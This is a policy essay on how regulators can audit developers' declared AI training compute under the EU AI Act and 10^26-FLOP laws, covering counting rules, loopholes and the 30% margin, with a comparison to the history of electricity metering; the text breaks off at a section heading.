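# Auditing declarations of AI training compute: what electricity and telephone metering can teach

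## What developers declare about training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have required developers who use more than a set number of operations to notify an authority, keep certain documents or publish certain information. Developers report the number themselves because no public body meters their machines, and the computation can no longer be measured once training has ended. Whether an outsider can still check the figure then is an open question, but the problem is older than AI. Electricity and telephone companies also bill for, and report to the state, quantities that customers and officials cannot see. Over more than a century, these companies and their regulators developed meters, tests and audits to make those quantities credible.

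### Operations, chips and clusters

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's equivalent of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP corresponds to the kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill, and FLOP/s to kilowatts, the rate of electricity use at one moment.

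A modern language model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. The long first stage, on general data, is called pre-training, and the later stages that shape the model's behaviour are called fine-tuning. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. Training and inference both use accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that carry out many multiplications at once. Developers connect thousands of accelerators through fast networks to form a cluster that can work on one model.

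A hardware-based estimate of training compute multiplies four quantities: the number of accelerators, the time they ran, the peak speed of each, and the share of that peak they achieved (utilisation). Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations after 29 days. An architecture-based estimate instead uses the design of the model and the amount of data it processed. The inputs to both estimates are in the developer's own records.

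Lawmakers wanted to identify risky models before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, gives four reasons for using compute as a stand-in for risk. Research on scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, shows that more compute tends to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate compute before training and know it before release. Compute costs money, so a threshold applies to the firms with the most resources. Finally, outsiders can in principle verify compute, because a company that rents out computing power could confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets.

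The verification argument is the weakest of these. The same study concludes that comprehensive verification is probably feasible only to a limited extent without new legal frameworks or international agreements. Legislators wrote training compute into law before the means of checking it existed, although it could be checked in principle.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission explains how it interprets that term in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under its rule of thumb, summarised in its *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model can still meet these criteria without being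 general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them.

Heavier duties begin at a threshold a hundred times higher. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities is classed as one "with systemic risk". Its provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The cumulative total includes more than pre-training, and the Commission's counting rules allow a 30% margin of error.

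The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when its model meets the compute threshold or from when "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information needed to show that the threshold is met. The law firm Freshfields lists the estimated amount of compute among the contents and adds that the notification may fall due before training is complete. The reason for such an early date, given in the Act's recitals and quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, providers are to make their estimate before pre-training starts under the guidelines, and may choose between the hardware-based and the architecture-based method.

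So the first figure the Commission receives can be a forecast made before training. An ex-post audit, which takes place after training, needs the amount of compute actually used. Erben and colleagues recommend three submissions: one when the developer has decided how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training, a more detailed one after training, and another when the model is final. They also recommend that the notification state the training time, the number and type of accelerators, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, so that a regulator can recalculate the compute. Article 52 does not include this schedule or list.

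Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including models well below 10^25, to state the finished model's training compute in their technical documentation. *Annex XI*, a copy of the Act's annex published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists what the documentation must include. Among the items are the computational resources used for training ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. Providers must keep the documentation up to date, but they give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only when the Office asks. Most of the relevant providers have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that signatories record compute and energy use on a standard form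 and keep the form for at least ten years. The compute figure for a model declared to be under 10^25 may therefore stay in the company's files for a decade without any official reading it.

Other people meter electricity, so a declared energy figure can help an auditor check declared compute, but only if the energy reading was taken independently of the FLOP count. Annex XI does not require such a reading. It allows a provider that does not know the model's energy use to base the figure on the computational resources used, as the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, also notes in *Energy and resource efficiency*. An energy figure produced that way will agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is false. A common method for estimating energy use is also still some way off. The Commission put it among its lower priorities for 2026, according to an internal document reported by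 Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

The documentation duty has a further gap for open models. Providers that release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, may be exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. That classification depends first on the compute total, so a provider that puts its open model's total at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can avoid having to keep the document that would record it. Outsiders can use the published architecture to help estimate the total, but they also need to know the amount of training data.

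If a model exceeds 10^25, its provider may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects them. The Commission can also designate a model on criteria other than compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can designate a model it discovers that the provider did not report. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require the list to include compute figures. Researchers and competitors, who might notice an implausible figure, therefore have no right to see them.

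These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The Office has no technical standard to check the answers against. Erben and colleagues found no standardised method for measuring training compute across different architectures and training methods. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write any standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), a research note.

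### The dispute over 10^25

The European threshold remains 10^25, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the Commission's website still displayed in late November. That text includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and the member states adopted in May 2026 and which postponed deadlines elsewhere in the Act. The Commission can change the threshold without another such law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it.

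Many people think the threshold already needs revising. In January 2025 France asked for a new one by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July Germany had joined it in pressing for a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a procedure for rebutting the presumption (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave a more practical reason in a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed the chapter would bind about 5 to 15 providers. Estimates they cite suggest that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 within a few years.

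Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the present one catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and evaluating them would use up the regulator's capacity. They also give a reason to lower it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through models as capable as those it once caught. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the aim is to watch the ten or twenty most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues prefer, but fall if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability. The European Commission's position is closer to the first aim. In a question-and-answer document, it describes updates, which could adjust the number or add further thresholds, as a way to keep singling out "the most advanced models".

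Other critics object to relying on compute alone. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the "unidimensional" thresholds as a significant shift from the Act's original technologically neutral approach. *Recital 111* of the Act calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Compute has become a worse predictor since lawmakers chose it. Erben and colleagues point to models that gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and to models that learn from data other models generated, neither of which a pre-training total captures well.

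The Commission has given mixed signals about updating the compute threshold. A headline summary of its internal plan for 2026, in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the threshold among the priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items set aside. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The case for raising the threshold seems strong if evaluation staff are the scarce resource, but doing so would do little for verification. A developer slightly above 10^26 would then have the same reason to understate its figure as a developer slightly above 10^25 has now.

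### The laws that use 10^26

California, New York and South Korea all set the training compute threshold where Erben and colleagues would, as did the US federal government while its order was in force. The jurisdictions differ much more in what they require developers to send to an authority.

| Law | Threshold | What goes to an authority | FLOP total required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Notification within two weeks; technical documentation on request | Yes, as an estimate and in the documentation |
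| California, SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Above 10^26 | Reports of serious safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments from large developers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Reports of serious safety incidents, among other filings | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | At least 10^26, with further criteria | Results of risk-management measures | Not named in the Act |
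| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Above 10^26 | Training activities, security measures, test results; capacity of large clusters | For clusters, as a rate |

Under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a model's training compute includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer that passes 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, covering matters such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Neither document has to state how much compute the training took, so the developer calculates the total privately and acts on the result. New York's law originally used a different definition that also included the cost of the compute, but amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's.

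South Korea left the training-compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it affects people. An operator whose system meets the threshold and the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry receives submissions only from operators that consider themselves covered.

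Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, went further by covering computing clusters as well as models. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). It also called for anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 FLOP/s to report its location and total computing power. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the reports would have shown the government roughly who was able to train a covered model, regardless of what those companies said about their models. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. None of the three laws that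 now use the 10^26 threshold requires an equivalent report on clusters.

### Understated figures and undeclared models

An audit of these declarations has to catch two kinds of failure, which Erben and colleagues treat separately. A developer may declare a model but understate its training compute, or it may carry out a large training run and declare nothing.

An understated figure gives the auditor a document, a named model and a company that must answer questions. The auditor can compare the hardware-based estimate with the architecture-based one, or ask the cloud company that supplied the chips. Erben and colleagues would require every provider to report both estimates, so a provider that understated its compute would have to make both false in a consistent way. The Commission's guidelines give up this easy check by letting providers choose one method.

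An auditor must first discover that an undeclared run took place. To help with this, the study suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, keeping a register of big clusters and their owners, protecting employees who report violations, and looking for models that perform much better than their stated or presumed compute would predict. Unusual performance is only a lead, because an efficient new algorithm produces the same signal as a hidden training run. Honest developers' models will stand out in this way more often as the link between compute and capability weakens.

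An understated figure can lead to a missing declaration when it falls below the threshold. Suppose a European developer uses 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it declares 1.2 × 10^25, the error has almost no legal effect, because the model falls under the same duties. If it calculates 0.9 × 10^25, it sends no notification, so the regulator doesn't receive the false figure. That figure should still be in the technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. In California, the developer need not have filed or published the figure, so an official who doubts the classification has to start from the released model and whatever the company has chosen to say about it.

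A developer can also declare a low figure without lying. Developers discard failed runs, generate training data with other models and build new models from old ones, and two honest engineers could put the same project on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP by counting different parts of that work. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition a regulator adopts also gives developers an incentive to design training so that it complies on paper while more of the computation goes uncounted.

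## What counts toward a model's FLOP total

European providers can settle some of these disagreements with an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The annex gives two formulas for training compute and lists the work that providers should count and the work they may leave out. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The annex, dated 18 July 2025, appears to be current. In late August 2026 the Commission still offered only the original text for download. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the guidelines two later dates, April 2026 and July 2026, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion and mentions no new counting rules.

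### The two formulas

The hardware-based estimate is

C = N · L · H · U

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, and U is their average utilisation. If the cluster contains several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each kind. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

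The Commission illustrates this formula with an unnamed image generator, Model B, which has one billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, so N · L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%. This gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

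Model B's total is almost exactly at the level above which the Commission's rule of thumb treats a model as general-purpose, but it relies on a guess of 50% utilisation. At 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. Over that range, Model B's total runs from 4.3 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the chip-hours are known.

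The architecture-based estimate, for a common type of language model, is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, it works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes about four operations: two to carry the error signal back to the previous layer of the network, and two to calculate and accumulate the parameter's own adjustment. Erben and colleagues note that a "frozen" parameter, one that the developer keeps fixed during training, costs four operations in all because the computer skips the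 adjustment.

Model A in the annex is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its total is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The token count includes repeated data. Another of the Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its token count is about 10 trillion. An outsider who knew only the size of that dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

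The short formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. The Commission limits the formula to models whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, but this test is too lenient. A model with a billion parameters would pass it with an input of a million tokens, even though attention would then account for most of the operations.

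A larger error can come from P. The formula is for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. For these, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. For a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 5.4 × 10^25 with all of them. An outsider who misread the design could put the model on the wrong side of the European threshold by a wide margin.

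### Work that counts and work that does not

A model can have two official totals. For the 10^23 FLOP criterion, the provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For 10^25 FLOP, the provider counts the cumulative amount, which under the Act's recitals includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that an AI model has produced). The Commission considers it impossible to list everything that counts because methods change too fast, so its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of work to include and work that providers may omit.

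Two other proposals use different rules. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on the project.

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
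|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted, except work done only for safety |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not counted if other models could reuse the data | Counted |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted if other models could reuse the data | Not counted if another developer released it free |
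| Training weights that the developer merges or reuses | Counted | Counted, with some exceptions | Counted, unless another developer released them free |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Counted if part of the project |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Not counted if it stays fixed while the main model trains | Counted |
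| Tests that only diagnose the model | Not counted | Not counted | Counted, except tests done only for safety |

The treatment of synthetic data can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. By the short formula, this takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected as the best of 5 trillion generated by another of the company's models, which has 200 billion parameters. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so the 5 trillion tokens took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the discarded samples count too, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. The total is therefore 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the company counted only the tokens it kept, the total would be 8.8 × 10^24, below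 the threshold.

The company could also bring its declared total back to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, without changing the model, by publishing the dataset online. Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because the Commission reasons that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reasoning makes sense for someone who finds the data on the internet, but the company that generated it knows where it came from.

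Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the Act's recitals suggest counting it. They argue that such data remains useful for other models, as human-written text does, and that counting it would penalise a company that generates data itself compared with one that buys it. They add that the compute behind one useful sample varies greatly with how many samples the developer rejects. The Commission's rule avoids this problem by counting every sample generated, but that number appears only in the developer's records.

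Erben and colleagues agree that when a model generates data for its own training, the compute used to generate that data should count. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so an estimate based only on the training passes would miss more than 99% of the compute.

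For merged models, the Commission includes the compute that went into all the combined weights (the parameters that a model learns in training). Erben and colleagues also add up the separate training of merged models, counting any shared base once. But for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, they would count only the largest. Five existing models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 4 × 10^24 FLOP when combined, compared with 2 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could hide compute this way, but they have seen no evidence that it would become common.

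In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. In Europe, the student's total includes the compute used to train it and to generate any private data the teacher produces for it, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A company could therefore train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a student that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would fall below the threshold, and the teacher might carry no duties of its own, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market.

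### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Even when engineers agree on which work to include, they can count its operations differently. They can count model FLOP, which are the operations the training calculation requires, or hardware FLOP, which are the operations the chips execute, including any they repeat.

The main source of repetition is a technique for saving memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. In a large model these take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them requires a second forward pass for each token, which raises the total from six operations per parameter to eight. For the imaginary model above, the training stage would then take 8.4 × 10^24 model FLOP but 1.12 × 10^25 hardware FLOP.

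Two honest engineers could report different FLOP totals for the same training stage if one multiplies parameters by tokens and the other reads the chips' activity records. The European Commission lets providers leave out the recomputation of activations, so it accepts the lower total. Casper and colleagues would count the recomputation because the developer did use that compute.

The hardware-based formula can give a total with or without repeated operations, depending on how U is defined. Erben and colleagues use model FLOP utilisation, which compares the rate of useful training work with the chip's peak rate and so excludes repeated operations. A developer that instead measures how many operations its chips execute will include them. The Commission defines U only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation, so an auditor has to ask how the provider measured it.

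Researchers also disagree about whether to count multiplications by zero. Some training methods switch off parts of the network at random or set many parameters to zero. Chips may still multiply by these zeros, even though the result is known in advance. Casper and colleagues would count these operations, while Erben and colleagues count only the non-zero parameters when a developer uses chips designed to skip the zeros.

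Some disputes about scope hardly affect the total. Erben and colleagues examine a late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, when the model is trained to favor better answers. A frozen copy of the model also processes each token, so each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. But the stage used only 150 million tokens and took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. An auditor can safely leave such items until last.

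### Numerical precision

A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Erben and colleagues support this rule because, they write, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit numbers. However, when operations in every format count equally, a developer that moves to a shorter format reaches the threshold sooner. The 10,000 H100s that need 29 days to perform 10^25 operations in 16-bit numbers would need about half as long in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, so the developer would pay for about half the chip time and have the same legal duties.

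Precision also matters when checking the figure, because it determines H in the hardware-based formula, though it does not appear in the architecture-based one. An auditor who knows the chips, hours and utilisation but assumes the wrong format can be out by a factor of two. Developers often mix formats within a single run, and sometimes run models with different formats on the same chip. For shared chips, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the shortest format, which may overstate the total but will not hide compute.

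Equal counting is harder to apply when a developer replaces ordinary multiplication altogether. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each parameter in about one bit and relies mostly on additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. They divide 6 by the energy saving, so the result reflects how much less energy the operations use, not how many the computer performs. If regulators accepted that adjustment, a developer could lower its declared total through energy efficiency alone, which equal counting otherwise prevents.

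### The 30% margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends. It also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

If a provider reports R, the true total may lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. A report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, is therefore acceptable for the imaginary model with synthetic data, even though that model's true total of 1.04 × 10^25 is above it. The same can happen to any model whose true total lies between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

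Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, a provider can report up to 23% less than the true amount or up to 43% more. If the Commission had instead set the margin at 30% of the true figure, providers could have reported up to 30% less, and models with up to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could have had acceptable estimates under the threshold.

The margin applies to estimates and does not raise the legal threshold. Article 51 refers to the computation used for training, and non-binding guidelines cannot amend it. If the provider's final records show 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, even if the provider forecast 8 × 10^24 in good faith. An auditor who finds the higher figure has shown that the provider should notify the Commission, but not that it broke the rules on estimation.

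To show that the estimate itself was unacceptable, the auditor must establish that the true total was above 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If the auditor's own measurement could be 20% too high, it must exceed about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to establish this. An outside auditor will therefore find it very hard to prove understatement when the true total is just above the threshold. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 8 × 10^24 would be much easier to catch.

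### Rules against creative accounting

Casper and colleagues expect developers to move work into whatever category the rules exempt. They propose seven principles for limiting this, and the most important is to count all the compute a developer uses and all the technical costs it incurs on a project. Under a narrower rule, developers could argue that some operations were not strictly necessary, that preparing data or training a teacher was not part of training the model, or that abandoned versions did not lead to the final one. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, for recommending that developers leave out repeated computation and discarded versions.

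Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The model learned partly by distillation from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the $6 million did not include R1's development. They conclude that the real cost was much greater, but they have no figure for the omitted cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related model, used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. The example shows how a developer can leave a contribution out of the published figure, but it is weaker evidence that the omitted compute was large.

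Under the principles proposed by Casper and colleagues, a developer need not count the compute used to make open models and datasets that others give away, because anyone can use these resources and the developer usually cannot find out how much compute went into them. Regulators could still count resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. This would do much to stop a company from lowering its total by publishing its own synthetic data. Casper and colleagues also treat formal partners as a single developer, so that companies cannot split a project between them to stay below a threshold.

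The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues do not want compute rules to discourage such work. Erben and colleagues reject exemptions of this kind because safety training is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities, and can itself improve them. For verification, Erben and colleagues have the better argument, because an exemption that depends on the developer's intention is hard to audit, and safety work that changes parameters runs on the same chips as any other training.

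The remaining principles concern procedure. Developers should be able to use reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable, but should explain them in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Regulators should update the standards and thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months, and set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. Generating data by machine costs less than paying people to write it but takes a lot of computation, so a developer can lower either total by raising the other. Erben and colleagues see little benefit in a cost threshold. They put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, but the price of computation falls every year, and there is no agreement on whether to count salaries or experiments.

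The itemised report would probably help an auditor most. If it listed pre-training, data generation, teacher models and failed runs separately, a regulator could recalculate the total under any definition and see which exclusions had kept it under the threshold. Counting the whole project is difficult because laboratories develop methods that they later use in many models. Casper and colleagues accept that some of this shared research will always be hard to assign to any one model.

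### Objections to FLOP as a regulatory measure

Some critics doubt a better definition would solve the problem. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind jointly published three objections to compute-based rules, which cover developers such as Google DeepMind.

They first argue that some operations improve a model much more than others. Pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length before it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, while training compute probably increased by less than 10%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because o1-high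 also uses more computation on each answer. Still, Epoch AI judges that the same extra compute would have made almost no difference if used for pre-training.

Compute for reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every three to five months at the time. Epoch AI is concerned by this growth because it will make the simple sum a steadily worse measure of capability. But the growth also partly resolves the objection, because a stage that starts at 10% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold will use as much compute as pre-training and clearly raise the total. A FLOP threshold is most likely to miss a new method while the method still uses little compute.

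Another objection is that official totals leave out important work, such as training teacher models and reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during training so that good answers become more likely. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. It also cites Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The objection only partly applies to the European rules, which count generating private synthetic data but not training teacher models and reward models.

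Finally, a model can do more after release if its developer connects it to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Those gains require no further training compute, so no method of counting training FLOP can detect them.

In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made similar criticisms, arguing that small models increasingly outperform larger ones and that the legal thresholds lack a scientific basis. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold does not have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate models on other grounds, and that the threshold's purpose should be to identify the most advanced ones. They consider computation after release a matter for the companies that deploy models, but would count the same techniques toward the total when a developer uses them during training.

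These replies work if the threshold only decides which models officials look at first. Epoch AI also accepts that use, and adds that the figure is comparable between organisations. The replies are less convincing if regulators treat a low total as evidence that a model is safe, because the Commission would then need another way to learn about capable models below the threshold.

Hooker also objected that the rules did not explain how to count operations in new architectures and number formats. Erben and colleagues answer that hardware-based measurement works for any training method, because it records how much the chips are used, whatever they are calculating. They advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques, since a hardware total cannot show which operations belonged to which technique. The Commission's list excludes several techniques. A meter on a cluster would also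 record failed experiments, reward models and recomputed activations, and an auditor would need the developer's records to subtract them.

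## How electricity came to be sold by tested meter

The first electricity suppliers also had to decide what to count. They began with lamps, tried hours and electric charge, and eventually settled on energy. The main scholarly history, Graeme Gooday's *The Morals of Measurement* (2004), examines why people in late Victorian Britain trusted some electrical instruments and distrusted others.

### From lamps to kilowatt-hours

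Until about 1890, households with electric light paid a fixed yearly sum based on their number of bulbs, according to Hofer (2004), a review of *The Morals of Measurement*. According to the Edison Tech Center's *Electric Meters*, the banker J. P. Morgan ran 106 lamps in New York from three in the afternoon until six in the morning and paid nothing extra, because Edison's company charged him only for sockets and bulbs. Suppliers knew how many devices a customer had but not how long they ran, and the hardware-based estimate uses both quantities.

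Charging per lamp was acceptable while all the lamps on a line went on and off together, but it became obsolete once customers could switch each lamp separately (Lawton, 2025, *History of Electric Metering and Intro to Power Measurements*). By then, inventors had built meters that recorded lamp-hours. Samuel Gardiner's 1872 meter worked on direct current. J. B. Fuller's 1878 meter worked on alternating current and was a clock that two coils drove while electricity flowed. Some companies fitted a clock to every lamp, which took too much time and money. Lamp-hours were also useless as a common unit once customers bought other appliances, because a motor and a lamp use very different amounts of electricity in an hour.

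Suppliers could account for the size of an appliance by measuring current in amperes and multiplying it by time. The resulting ampere-hours are proportional to energy if the voltage stays constant. In Encyclopedia.pub's example, 100 ampere-hours on a 200-volt supply equal 20 kilowatt-hours.

The voltage often varied. *Standards for Electric Service* (1916), the US Bureau of Standards' Circular 56, surveyed the rules for American electricity suppliers and noted that variations of 5% were not uncommon even at the largest companies. By its figures, a tungsten lamp at 95% of its rated voltage draws 97% of its normal current but only 92% of its normal power, so a customer who paid by the ampere-hour would pay 97% of the usual price for 92% of the energy. Alternating-current motors caused a further error, because an ampere-hour meter also counts the part of their current that flows back and forth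 without delivering energy.

A watt-hour meter avoids both errors by combining current and voltage at every moment and adding up the results. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour. *Electricity as (big) data* points out that this unit lets a supplier charge for a light bulb, an air conditioner and a computer on the same scale.

Even so, the kilowatt-hour did not measure the light that customers wanted. A lamp at 95% of its normal voltage gives only 83% of its normal light, and less light for each unit of energy. State regulators did not adjust the unit for this, but set separate limits on voltage variation, in some states as tight as 3%. Whether to weight FLOP by their effect on a model's capabilities is a similar choice, and the electrical precedent favours keeping the unit simple and regulating quality separately.

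### Edison's chemical meter

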